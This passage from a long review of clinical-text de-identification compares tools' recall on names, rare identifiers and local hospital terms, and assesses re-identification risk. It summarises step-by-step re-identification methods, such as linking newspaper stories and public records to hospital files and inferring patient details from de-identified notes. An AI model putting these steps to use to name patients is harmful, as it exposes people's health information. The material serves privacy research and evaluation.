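| Radiology reports, Toronto children's hospital | 14.2% | 56.5% | 49.6% |

The comparison on the nursing notes favoured the dictionary programs because their developers had built both on notes from the same hospital. Neamatullah and colleagues had developed theirs on these very notes, and it came with lists of local names and places drawn from them. Burkin found that removing the lists lowered the program's recall on all identifiers only from 97.3% to 96.1%, but its rules had also been fitted to the notes.

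Both dictionary programs did much worse on other texts. In the 2006 benchmark, invented names such as "Linemase D. Jesc", which no dictionary contains, had replaced the real ones, and the tagger did better than either program. On the Toronto reports, which contained real names, none of the tools found more than 57%.

Moore and colleagues suggest that the tagger failed because most names in its training notes appear at the top of the document, near the record number, whereas nurses mention names anywhere. That is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the Google tagger also learned from the i2b2 2014 notes and found 92.9% of the names in the same nursing notes. Moore and colleagues scored their tools against the Google team's marking of those notes. Their RoBERTa tagger also missed more than a quarter of the names in the i2b2 2014 test notes, so its errors were not limited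 to notes from an unfamiliar hospital.

Another RoBERTa tagger trained on the i2b2 2014 notes found 97.9% of names and 97.2% of dates in the Oxford reports that Kuo and colleagues used, even though those reports came from a different country. The 39% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a trained tagger usually loses in a new hospital, though it shows that the loss can be very large. Because taggers trained on the same notes can perform very differently, a hospital cannot predict the loss from the training corpus alone and has to test the tool on its own notes.

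### Names from outside the training text

Tools may encounter unfamiliar names even in familiar kinds of notes. On average, the nine tools that Xiao and colleagues tested were better at finding rare names associated with White Americans than more common names associated with Asian Americans. Some names, such as "An", are also English words, but this does not fully explain the gap. When the team compared only first names that are also English words, the order of the groups stayed much the same for most tools.

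Zambare and colleagues tested this more broadly in 2026. They tested their taggers, which had been trained on notes with American identifiers, using 500 notes whose computer-generated identifiers followed Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali conventions. The notes were still in English, as they would be in a large English-speaking city with patients from many backgrounds. The team changed addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers as well as names.

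The table gives recall for all identifiers combined. For its last column, the researchers retrained BERT on a mixture of conventions that excluded the one being tested.

| Identifiers in the test notes | BERT, US training | ClinicalBERT, US training | Llama-70B, instructions only | BERT, mixed training without this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 99% | 99% | 97% | – |
| Mandarin | 80% | 87% | 96% | 99.3% |
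| Spanish | 77% | 84% | 95% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 80% | 97% | 97% | 99.7% |
| French | 83% | 87% | 97% | 99.3% |
| Bengali | 75% | 97% | 96% | 99.5% |

BERT found every British name but only about 59% of Hindi names and 52% of Bengali ones. It found about 91% of Mandarin names but only 80% of all Mandarin identifiers, so it must have done considerably worse on addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. Recall differed little between male and female names.

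Llama-70B, which was given instructions but no training for the task, lost almost no recall. Its precision was lower, ranging from 62% to 81% on the five sets. The taggers' precision stayed at about 99%, so almost all their errors were identifiers they missed.

Extra training restored nearly all the lost recall. When the team trained BERT on every convention, including British, Australian and Canadian English, its recall was at least 99.5% on each. This figure may overstate BERT's ability, because the program that generated the identifiers has only a small stock for some languages, and BERT could have seen many of the test names during training. The results in the last column are better evidence. For that column, BERT was trained without Bengali identifiers and still found 99.5% of them. It apparently needed variety more than examples from each culture. The lowest comparable result for the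 three taggers was 95.1%, for ClinicalBERT on Mandarin.

Xiao and colleagues found that the variety of names in training matters as much as the medical text around them. They retrained NeuroNER, a tagger already trained on clinical notes. Clinical text with diverse names raised its recall on names from 95% to 98%, but the same text with only popular names lowered it to 87%.

A tool can also adapt to a particular hospital with fairly few marked examples. Hartman and colleagues found that about 20 marked names were enough to improve their tagger on radiology notes, and about 100 on the more varied nursing notes. With about 1,000 names from a set of discharge notes, it did as well as a tagger trained fully on such notes.

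Names and dates are therefore easy to find only with a tool that suits the text, and hospitals can easily improve the match because their notes contain so many examples. Few notes contain pager numbers. The number in line 1 has no distinctive shape, is on no list and resembles hardly any examples from which a tool could learn, so without the word "pager" beside it, a tool would have little to identify it by.

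## Why rare identifiers are missed

Any of four problems could make a tool miss the pager number in Ruth Marsh's note. Examples are scarce, the format is not fixed, the digits look harmless, and only an insider would recognise them without the word "pager". These problems have different remedies, and the best way to separate their effects is to look at identifiers that have only some of them. Email addresses, for example, are rare in clinical notes but all have a similar format.

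### The open-ended item on the Safe Harbor list

The last item, labelled (R) in HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), is open-ended and covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code."

HHS gives examples of identifying numbers, codes and characteristics. The number is a clinical trial record number. The codes include the barcodes that hospitals attach to records and medications, which are often unique to one patient. They also include codes that a hospital computes from an identifier with a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a scrambled string. Unless the hospital adds a secret key, a recipient can run the same formula over a list of names and look for matches. The characteristic is an occupation that fits one person, "current President of State University". In a separate example about free text, a record mentions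 that the patient is the university's executive vice president, and HHS requires the hospital to remove this.

The university examples show why item (R) is hard to apply with software. A tool that looks for occupations would find "porter at the state university" as easily as "president of the state university". To remove only the second, it would need to know that a university has many porters but only one president, and the note does not contain that fact. Ruth Marsh's job as the airport's falconer would probably also fall under item (R), because an airport is unlikely to have more than one.

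A programmer can write a pattern for fax numbers, and a tagger can learn them from examples, because fax numbers resemble one another. A trial record number, a barcode and a university presidency have nothing in common except that each identifies one person. No list of patterns can cover such a varied category, and labelled examples of past cases do little to help a tagger find a new kind. HHS limits the duty to remove identifiers from free text to those that are recognisable as identifiers, but this limit does not specify who must be able to recognise them.

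### Scarce examples and varied ones

Deleger, Molnar and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification*, provide the clearest evidence on how scarcity differs from lack of format. They marked 30,815 identifiers in 3,503 notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati and trained taggers on the marked notes. Their categories covered the whole Safe Harbor list, including "other" for identifiers that fitted no other category.

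The notes contained only 14 email addresses. The tagger had difficulty learning their format from so few, so the team wrote a pattern for them by hand. Scarcity was the only problem here, because email addresses have a familiar format that a programmer can describe in one line.

Scarcity explains the tagger's other errors much less well. The table shows how many identifiers of each kind the tagger missed in a separate set of notes.

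| Kind | Number in the notes | Left unmarked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1,744 | 32 | 2% |
| Names | 952 | 38 | 4% |
| Other | 410 | 138 | 34% |
| Ages | 209 | 27 | 13% |
| Institutions | 186 | 23 | 12% |
| Phone numbers | 164 | 8 | 5% |
| ID numbers | 124 | 3 | 2% |
| Locations | 56 | 3 | 5% |

"Other" was the third most common category, and the tagger did far worse on it than on any other category. ID numbers were less than a third as common, and the tagger missed almost none of them. Deleger and colleagues found that a couple of hundred marked examples were enough for good results on phone numbers, which follow regular patterns, and ID numbers, which come after obvious cues such as "MRN:" (medical record number). A couple of thousand examples were not enough for "other".

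A tagger therefore does better when it has seen more examples similar to the identifier it is tagging. Even a large category can contain very few examples of any one sort, so collecting more notes is a slow way to address item (R), since many of the new examples will be unlike the old ones.

Two people who had not worked on the gold standard marked a tenth of the notes, and both did worst on the "other" category. One found 66% of the "other" identifiers. The second found 81%, but more than half of what that reader marked as "other" was wrong. The taggers' scores combining recall and precision were well above those of both readers.

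### Rare identifiers with a fixed format

If variety is the main problem, a tool that knows the formats should find even rare identifiers. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested something close to this in *Generative Data Refinement*. They compared a language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, with a commercial service that runs a separate detector for each kind of identifier. Most of the service's detectors match patterns and look for telltale words nearby. The test covered 108 kinds of identifier, including the driver's licence numbers of each Canadian province.

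The team built its test sentences as follows.

1. For each kind, a program generated identifiers in exactly the right format, including any check digits.
2. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a short passage or dialogue that gave the identifier away. About half of these also named the type of identifier, and the rest contained only the identifier itself.
3. Where the identifier was a number, the model wrote a second passage that used the same digits, without hyphens or other separators, as something harmless such as a scientific measurement.

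This produced over 20,000 sentences. The language model received one general instruction for all 108 kinds, with no examples. Its recall was 99% and its precision 80%. The specialised detectors reached 53% and 52%.

These conditions were easy for the language model, which had written the sentences itself. Each sentence was built around one identifier, whereas a clinical note may have a pager number among thirty test results. The harmless numbers also lacked the separators that many real identifiers have. The model's 99% recall is therefore close to a best case. The detectors had the same clean sentences and perfectly formatted numbers but still missed nearly half of the identifiers. Many detectors probably depended on the telltale words that half the sentences left out.

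When identifiers have a fixed format, researchers can also generate the missing examples. Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Gemini Flash 8B, on 10,000 generated sentences, and it then had higher recall and precision than the larger model. Researchers can't do the same for a hospital's pager numbers or building names without first finding out what they look like at that hospital.

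### Numbers that look harmless

Clinical notes are full of numbers that don't identify anyone, but some look like identifiers. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. The Cincinnati tagger often marked pain scores such as "2/10" as dates.

The same resemblance that makes tools remove too much also makes them miss identifiers. Suppose a collection of notes contains 1,000 harmless four-digit numbers for every pager number. A detector that finds every pager number and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise ten false alarms for each real one, so its precision will be 9%. A developer who finds that unacceptable will make the detector stricter, and it will start to miss pager numbers. Training can have the same effect without anyone choosing it, because a tagger that treats every four-digit number as harmless will be right about 99.9% of them.

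Maths lessons are an extreme case of software mistaking other text for identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,000 online tutoring sessions from which the provider had already removed identifiers with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detection software. More than 99% of the items Presidio removed as driver's licence numbers were something else. In one message, it apparently deleted the decimals from the answer to 9351 ÷ 7.

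The provider could not share the original transcripts, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model use the surrounding conversation to judge each removal, then fill the gap with invented text. They checked samples of the output and ran several detectors on the restored transcripts. The table compares Presidio with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also received a label showing whether each message came from a mathematical passage.

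| | Presidio | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| False dates | 3,386 | 16 |
| False driver's licence numbers | 344 | 0 |
| Precision, all kinds | 25% | 89% |
| Recall, all kinds | 75% | 76% |

The test may favour language models because one helped decide which items were real, but the difference in false dates is too large for this bias to be the main cause.

Most of the improvement came from changing the tool, and the extra label added very little. Gemini 3 Pro had 89% precision and 76% recall when given only a list of the kinds of information to find. Inside mathematical passages, adding the label raised its precision from 80% to 82% and its recall from 59% to 62%.

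Even so, Gemini's 16 false dates far outnumbered the three real dates in the transcripts. Its 6% precision on dates means that it found only one of the three. When an identifier is that rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Gemini also found a smaller share of the identifiers in mathematical passages (62%) than elsewhere (82%). Numbers that look like identifiers may explain part of this gap, but they cannot explain all of it, because most identifiers in the transcripts are names.

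### Why rules did better than training for so long

Until language models became available, the choice was between rules and trained taggers, and Deleger and colleagues noted that rules usually did better on rare kinds of identifier. People can write rules from what they already know, but a tagger learns only from examples, and there may be a dozen or none for a rare kind.

Deleger and colleagues trained and tested a tagger on the Boston nursing notes, where identifiers are sparse. It found 58% of the identifiers, against 97% for the dictionary program that Neamatullah and colleagues had fitted to the same notes. A tagger with the same design found about 94% in a set of discharge summaries where identifiers were more plentiful. When the team adjusted the tagger to remove more borderline words, its recall on the nursing notes rose to 74%, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. The large gap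 in recall between the two collections suggests that the tagger had too few examples to learn from in the nursing notes.

Rules can also handle identifiers that have no fixed format if the programmer describes the harmless numbers instead of every kind of identifying number. Kayaalp, Browne and colleagues took this approach with their tool at the US National Library of Medicine, as described in *De-identification of Address, Date, and Alphanumeric Identifiers in Narrative Clinical Reports*. The tool treats each string containing digits roughly as follows.

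1. It ignores the string if it contains only one digit.
2. It marks the string as an identifier if a word such as "protocol" or "number" comes before it, or if it has nine or ten digits.
3. It keeps the string if it looks like clinical data, for instance because a unit of measurement follows it.
4. It marks most of what remains as identifiers.

The tool would remove "4417" even without the word "pager", because nothing about the number suggests a dose or a test result.

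Kayaalp and colleagues tested the tool on 3,093 reports from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. The reports contained 4,165 words or numbers that were part of identifiers such as record and protocol numbers. The tool missed two of them. MIST, a tagger trained on 1,140 other reports from the same hospital, missed 27, and the Boston program missed 2,544.

Rules written for one hospital can miss identifiers used at another. The Boston program missed 659 of the 660 numbers that the research hospital had given its study protocols, presumably because its developers had never needed a rule for them. MIST, a tagger with local examples, missed three, though rules written for this hospital did even better. Kayaalp and colleagues accepted that MIST might beat their own tool on notes from elsewhere.

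Across dates, addresses and numbers together, the tool also deleted 5,370 harmless words, compared with 3,143 for MIST. The tool's errors amount to about five in every thousand harmless words, which is a small loss in dictated reports. The rate would be much higher in a maths lesson, where nearly every number would lack a unit.

### Identifiers that only insiders recognise

Some identifiers are ordinary words or abbreviations whose meaning depends on where the writer works. Posada and colleagues suggest this is one reason their Stanford tagger did much worse on another hospital's phone numbers, ID numbers and hospital names. Facility acronyms and phone conventions differ between hospitals, and those used elsewhere were rare in the Stanford training notes. They did not test this explanation separately.

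Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, which used 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers, including local ones such as "TCH" for the hospital and "Mark Wallace Tower" for one of its buildings. Dates and names made up 94% of the marks. The two categories richest in local identifiers, places and "other unique ID", had only about 200 marks in total, so their percentages are rough.

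The team compared eight language models with several conventional tools. One of these tools was Stanford's TiDE, a forerunner of TIDE 2.0, which combines patterns, a tagger and a search for the patient's own details. The language models all first received the same instructions, which listed the 18 Safe Harbor items with examples.

TiDE found every medical record number but only 65% of places, 48% of phone numbers and 15.7% of "other unique ID". The four best language models found about 97% of phone numbers on average. The best models still found only 50% to 78% of "other unique ID".

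TiDE ran without the list of patient details it normally receives, because the language models had no such list either. This probably lowered its recall on patients' names and phone numbers. It matters less for "TCH" or a building name, which a list of one patient's details would be unlikely to contain. Palacios and colleagues also ran TiDE on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained standard identifiers and few local ones. TiDE found about 97% of the identifiers in those notes with or without the list, the highest recall of any system, compared with only 76% in the cancer notes. Other differences between the two sets may have contributed, but the result fits the explanation that TiDE misses local identifiers and unusual number formats.

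#### What happened when the instructions named the local kinds

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the best balance of recall and precision but missed 211 identifiers. Of these, 61 were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, 15 names of buildings or facilities and 8 department or clinic codes.

Palacios and colleagues then added four kinds of local identifier to the instructions:

- staff names next to professional titles
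- pager numbers and internal phone extensions
- names and abbreviations of institutions
- names of buildings and facilities

With these additions, the model recovered 48 of the 61 local misses, and its recall on "other unique ID" rose from 55% to 79%. But it also deleted more clinical text, so the team wrote a third version that listed things to keep, such as clock times, drug doses and laboratory values. The table shows the effect of each version.

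| Instructions given to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recall, 100 notes | Precision, 100 notes | Recall, 10 re-marked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 Safe Harbor items | 95.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| The same, with four local kinds added | 97.5% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| The same, with a list of things to keep | 96.9% | 82.9% | 98.1% |

The last column comes from the team's discovery that the annotators had missed some identifiers. The language models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring had counted these as errors. The team picked the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, and an expert examined 49 of the disputed items in context. All 49 were real identifiers, including codes for particular operating rooms. The team then marked every occurrence of those terms in the ten notes, which added 227 marks to the original 1,531.

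On these ten notes, the basic instructions appeared to give 97.2% recall, but this fell to 84.7% with the extra marks. Some of the apparent loss of precision in the other two versions must therefore have come from correctly removing identifiers that the annotators had overlooked.

The ten notes are a poor guide to the other 90, because the team chose them for their disagreements. The method also favours the models, since the new marks came from terms that the models had found. The team wrote its extra instructions after studying errors on the same 100 notes it then used to measure the improvement. A fair comparison would use one set of notes to write the instructions and another to test them.

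The law may not require removing all these local terms. Palacios and colleagues argue that they fall under item (R), but thousands of children share the abbreviation "TCH", and Safe Harbor allows staff names to stay. The stronger reason for removing a hospital's name is that it can help identify a patient when the note also contains a rare diagnosis and a date.

#### Instructions or ability

Palacios and colleagues conclude that these failures come from the model's instructions rather than its abilities. A list of only the 18 Safe Harbor items gives the model no reason to remove "TCH".

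The model improved without any training. The team also tried 14 arrangements in which models reviewed or voted on one another's output, but none did better overall than one model with good instructions. The team's explanation is that a second reading adds no new information about which local terms count as identifiers.

In the Antwerp study, Hellemans and colleagues found that OpenAI's general privacy filter and a rule-based Belgian program both missed every profession because neither had a category for professions. The local tagger, which had such a category, found 73% of them.

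Other results are harder to explain by instructions alone. With identical instructions, the best models' recall on "other unique ID" ranged from 50% to 78%, so some models must have been better at the task. For one model, MiniMax M2.5, naming the local kinds of identifier lowered recall by 14 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 still missed 13 of its 61 local identifiers, mostly names embedded in longer clinical phrases, and about a fifth of "other unique ID" overall. In the maths transcripts, a general reminder about mathematical content lowered Gemini 3 Pro's recall from 76% to 74%, though a difference that small could be chance.

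The Houston instructions named kinds of identifiers and also listed actual abbreviations, such as "TCH" and "TXCH". Abbreviations accounted for 38 of the 61 misses, so part of the gain may come from the list itself, and a programmer could add the same words to a rule-based tool's dictionary. The experiment does not show how well the model would find unlisted abbreviations.

Instructions appear to be the easiest remedy for local identifiers, though only a capable model can follow them. They help only if somebody knows which identifiers to describe, and even trained staff can miss some. The annotators in Houston had training in local identifiers and still overlooked 227 in ten notes. The language models helped find identifiers the annotators had missed, and another hospital could likewise have staff review whatever a model removes that its annotators did not mark. Such a review cannot find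 identifiers that both the models and the annotators overlooked, and the recall figures from Houston also leave these out.

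## Why health information is left in the text

Software misses Ruth Marsh's pager number because it cannot recognise the number, but it leaves "Known Erdheim-Chester disease, on vemurafenib" in the note because it is not set up to remove diagnoses. This is deliberate in clinical notes, which are shared for their clinical content. In other kinds of text, a person's illness may be the detail that most needs to be removed, and many tools have no label for it.

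### Two tasks with opposite aims

When a hospital shares notes, it removes details that identify the patient and keeps the health information. An employer or a court may need to do the reverse. Suppose a company wants to send staff messages to an outside contractor, and one message reads "Dana is off again, the dialysis is wearing her out." Replacing "Dana" with a label would do little to protect her if the contractor can see who was absent that week. Deleting "dialysis" would protect her better, and the contractor probably doesn't need the word. Chatbot logs, witness statements and personnel files raise the same problem.

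Unlike a name, which nearly always refers to a person, a health word often refers to nobody in particular. Someone who asks a chatbot "What is the difference between dialysis and a transplant?" may be a patient, a nurse or a pupil with homework. A tool that deletes every medical word will ruin harmless questions like this one. A more selective tool has to work out whether the text links the illness to a person, and that link may be several messages back. For example, "My sister has the same thing" discloses a diagnosis without containing a medical term if an earlier message named the illness.

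### What the label lists cover

In April 2026, OpenAI released a small tagger called Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026). Its eight labels cover names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and passwords or other credentials, but not health information. OpenAI trained it to focus on personal identifiers and often to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person. In Dana's message, it would presumably replace the name and leave the mention of dialysis. An operator who wants diagnoses removed has to train the tagger further on examples with diagnoses marked, because new labels can't be added through instructions.

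OpenAI suggests using Privacy Filter on emails, customer support transcripts and AI training text, where health details can appear anywhere. It also advises extra caution with medical, legal and personnel text, and warns against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity.

Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists 42 kinds of item that its open-source detector can find. One of them is a person's nationality, religion or political group, which is not strictly an identifier, but the only items related to health are medical licence numbers, British NHS numbers and Australian Medicare numbers. Users can add their own detectors.

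Some vendors do offer health labels. Protecto's *Protecting PHI Beyond Names and ID Numbers* announces labels for diagnoses, medications, medical codes, blood types and body measurements, and describes healthcare items as not covered by older tools. hoop.dev's *Microsoft Presidio* includes a label for medical terms that is not in Microsoft's own list, so the name of the underlying product doesn't reliably indicate what a particular installation removes. None of the studies described so far tested these labels.

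Software can find clinical terms. Microsoft's *Supported Text Analytics for health entity categories* describes a separate service that labels diagnoses, classes of medication, and qualifiers such as "burning" or "acute". An operator could run it over staff messages and delete whatever it marks. Presidio and Privacy Filter lack these labels because their developers set out to remove other kinds of information.

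### The case that useful notes cannot be anonymous

Leaving diagnoses in clinical notes would be harmless if they had nothing to do with who the patient is. Some researchers argue that they always do, and that better software cannot change this. The argument has three steps:

1. A clinical note is useful only if its clinical content stays in.
2. Clinical content depends partly on who the patient is.
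3. A useful note therefore always keeps some link to the patient.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm wrote in 2009 that data "can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at New York University present the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A patient's identity has arrows to three groups of facts: protected details such as date of birth and postcode, medical facts, and everything else, such as hobbies. All three groups have arrows to the note.

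De-identification removes protected details from the note, but a reader can still use the medical facts to work out what kind of person the patient is, and from that, the deleted details. In the team's example, a note has the date of birth and postcode blanked out but mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. The reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

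The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems, because "some link" could be a fact that half the population shares, such as the patient's sex. Neither US nor EU law requires removing every link, and both allow a slight risk of identification. The practical questions are how strong the link is and whether a hospital could weaken it by removing some of the clinical content.

### How closely diagnoses point to a person

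A patient's combination of diagnoses can be very distinctive. Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010), in *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy*, examined the diagnosis codes of about 2,800 Vanderbilt patients who had taken part in a genetic study. The codes came from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list that hospitals use for billing. More than 96% of the patients had a set of codes that singled them out in a population of 1.2 million.

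A few diagnoses together can single out a patient. Suppose each of three conditions affects one patient in a hundred, independently of the others. Among 1.2 million patients, the expected number with all three is 1.2 million × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1.2. Real illnesses tend to occur together, as diabetes and high blood pressure do, so it usually takes a few more diagnosis codes to single someone out. Patients with long medical histories have many such codes.

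A record can be unique without revealing who the patient is. To name these patients, somebody would need a second set of records that pairs the same codes with names. A hospital employee might have access to one, but a neighbour who knows about a single operation would not.

Sweeney (2015), in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, tested what an outsider could do with public information. Sweeney paid Washington State $50 for a file of all 648,384 hospital stays there in 2011. The file contained no names or street addresses.

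1. A search of a newspaper archive found stories about people in hospital that year, usually after a road accident or an assault. After Sweeney set aside those treated in other states, 81 people remained.
2. Online public records supplied each person's date of birth and postcode.
3. Sweeney translated the event in the story into a broad diagnosis code. Road accidents, for example, have codes beginning E81 or E82.
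4. A program looked for hospital records that agreed on sex, age, hospital, month, postcode and diagnosis. If nothing fitted, it tried again without one or two of these details. It accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted.

The program matched 35 of the 81 people (43%) to a single record. Another 21 fitted two or more records, and 25 fitted none. A reporter called 14 of the 35 and reached eight, who all confirmed the match. Eight confirmations are only enough to conclude that the method was probably right more than about 69% of the time, although Sweeney argues that any errors must have come from the source data. Sweeney also gave five difficult cases to a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine, who solved all five by searching the web.

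Ten of the 35 records contained sensitive information unrelated to the news story, such as a sexually transmitted disease or drug dependency. Most of these ten people had been in road accidents. The newspaper had printed one harmless medical fact about each person, which helped to identify a record containing sensitive ones.

The file contained 5,232 stays for road accidents and 1,612 for assaults, so knowing that a patient was in a road accident cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 120, and knowing that they were assaulted cuts it by a factor of about 400. Knowing the patient's sex only cuts it roughly in half. But 5,232 candidates are far too many to identify one person, so the match also needed the postcode, the month and the age.

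Safe Harbor would have removed or coarsened most of those other details, leaving at most the first three digits of the postcode. States do not have to follow the HIPAA rules when they release such files. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a later study of hospital data from Maine and Vermont, reports that only three of the 33 states that released them met the HIPAA standard. Sweeney's 43% is therefore good evidence that outsiders can identify patients from loosely protected data, but it does not measure the risk from data that comply with Safe Harbor.

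### Trimming the clinical content

To weaken the link, a hospital could make the diagnoses vaguer or remove some of them. The standard way to make a code vaguer is to cut off its last digits. Code 562.11 means diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, and 562 covers a wider family of related conditions. Loukides and colleagues found that broader codes changed the proportion of identifiable records by less than 2%, and that the hospital would have had to delete over 99% of the three-digit codes to prevent re-identification.

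Hiding only the combinations of codes that could identify a patient is less destructive. Scientific American's *Researchers aim to prevent identity theft from medical records* reports that Loukides, Malin and another Vanderbilt colleague proposed a method of anonymising medical records. VUMC's *Research shows patient privacy big data can coexist* (2016) describes how Malin's team later tested an algorithm for hiding identifying combinations of codes. The tests took place at Vanderbilt, Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago and Marshfield Clinic in Wisconsin. The team knew from earlier work that longer records and more complicated patients need more information removed.

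This weakens the claim that all clinical content has to stay. A study of bowel disease may not need every patient's history of sprained ankles. But somebody has to decide in advance what the study needs, and one clinical fact often affects how another is interpreted. If a hospital deleted line 3 of Ruth Marsh's note, the hip pain in line 4 would look like an ordinary injury. Erdheim-Chester disease affects the bones, so a researcher who knew she had it might suspect a different cause.

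#### Why a description is harder to delete than a code

Health information is harder to trim from free text than from coded fields. The ninth edition of the ICD has more than 15,000 codes, but a program can store them all and look for them in a known column of the file. A doctor can describe the same illness in many ways, anywhere in the text.

To a clinician, the phrase "the rash after her transplant" may well suggest graft-versus-host disease, in which donated cells attack the patient's body. A program with a list of diagnoses would find nothing to delete, because the phrase does not name the disease. A service that labels clinical terms would probably mark "rash" and "transplant". Deleting only "rash" would leave the more revealing word. Even if both words are deleted, the next line may name an anti-rejection drug, which could also reveal the transplant.

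Other descriptions contain no medical vocabulary. "Can't manage the stairs since the spring and sleeps in the chair" suggests heart failure to many doctors, but each word in it is ordinary. It is hard to tell where the health information begins and ends, so two annotators marking it for removal could easily choose different spans. There is also no broader category to replace it with, as there is when the code 562.11 becomes 562, so a person or a language model would have to rewrite the sentence.

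Inferring a diagnosis from a description is much easier than removing every description from the text, because one usable phrase may be enough to identify the illness. Sweeney used simple rules and keyword searches to turn newspaper accounts into diagnosis codes for 72 of 90 people.

### What a language model recovered from de-identified notes

To test their argument on free text, Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, and removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used de-identification program. They then trained BERT to guess facts about the patient from what remained, using 80% of the patients for training and a separate 10%, about 17,000 people, for testing.

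#### Guessing the patient's borough

One of these facts was which of New York's five boroughs the patient lived in, if any. The team measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who fits a description above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Suppose a model scores five patients on how likely they are to live in Brooklyn. The two who live there score 0.6 and 0.3, and the other three score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each Brooklyn patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The Brooklyn patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

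| What the model read | AUC for home borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50.0% |
| Diagnosis only | 58.6% |
| De-identified note | 78.4% |
| Original note | 82.8% |

Diagnosis weakly predicts a patient's borough because illness varies from place to place. The team's maps show that the average burden of serious illness among the hospital's patients differed several-fold between postcodes, as did the proportion with government insurance. But a score of 58.6% means that the model ranks a pair of patients correctly only about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, and even the correct borough would leave hundreds of thousands of residents as possible matches.

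The de-identified notes gave a much stronger signal. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that Safe Harbor leaves in, since the original notes scored only 4.4 points higher. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the original notes evidently seldom stated where patients lived. If they had regularly done so, a model reading them should have scored close to 100%. De-identification therefore had little to remove on this point, and the gap may not be as small for other protected details.

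The team also does not show which parts of the de-identified notes allowed the model to predict the borough. Some of the information must come from details such as jobs, families and accidents. Philter may also have missed some clinic or place names, and the paper does not report how many errors it made. The hospital system has three sites, and if their staff write in different styles, the model could have learned to recognise the site instead of anything about the patient.

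#### From guesses to individuals

The team then simulated an attack on individual patients.

1. A separate model guessed each of six details from the note: the patient's sex, the borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's postcode had above-average income, and whether the insurance was public or private.
2. For each detail, the attacker kept the model's top guess or its top few guesses.
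3. The attacker searched a database for every patient who matched.
4. The attacker picked one of those patients at random.

The chance of identifying the right patient is the probability that the matching group contains them, divided by the group's size. A larger group is more likely to contain the patient but makes it harder to pick the right person from it. The models identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time but did only slightly better than chance on the month of the note. The researchers tried every combination of settings, and the best one identified the right patient in 0.34% of cases, about 37 times the 0.0091% achieved by always guessing the most common value.

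The baseline is equivalent to picking a patient at random. If a share *p* of *N* patients has the most common values, the right patient is in that group with probability *p*, and a random pick from the group then succeeds with probability 1/(*pN*), so the overall probability is 1/*N*. The reported baseline is about one in 11,000, which suggests that the attacker was searching only the 17,000 or so test patients. A success rate of 0.34% is equivalent to narrowing those patients down to about 294 and picking one at random.

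The rate would fall in a larger database. With ten times as many patients of the same mix, each matching group would be ten times larger, and the success rate would drop to about 0.034%. This undermines the paper's most striking figure, an estimate that accepting a 0.34% risk across 278 million urban Americans would expose more than 800,000 people. That estimate would hold only if everybody's notes were in circulation and the attacker could search each note against a list of patients about as short as the experiment's.

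The attack also assumed that the database included every patient. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that real attackers can use voter lists and leaked records. But a voter list does not give a person's insurance or the month of a hospital note, so an attacker would need something close to the hospital's own administrative records. Training the models also required notes from the same hospital, paired with the correct answers. About 1,000 notes were enough to beat random guessing, so one leaked batch might be enough, but the researchers did not test models trained at one hospital on notes from another.

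Other features of the experiment make the attack weaker than a real one could be. BERT is very small by 2026 standards, and picking at random from the final group is a crude last step. Someone with a strong language model and a web browser could search for the falconer or the dressage rider. The 0.34% is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a patient with an extremely rare disease, who might be the only match.

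The experiment shows convincingly that de-identified notes still reveal a good deal about what kind of person a patient is, but the evidence that an outsider could then name ordinary patients is much weaker.

Jiang and colleagues recommend controlling who can see the notes, with stricter vetting and regular audits for riskier data. Washington State did something similar after Sweeney's study. It made summary tables free to anyone, sold a reduced file to buyers who signed an agreement, and required a review before releasing the full version.

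### Clinical facts deleted by mistake

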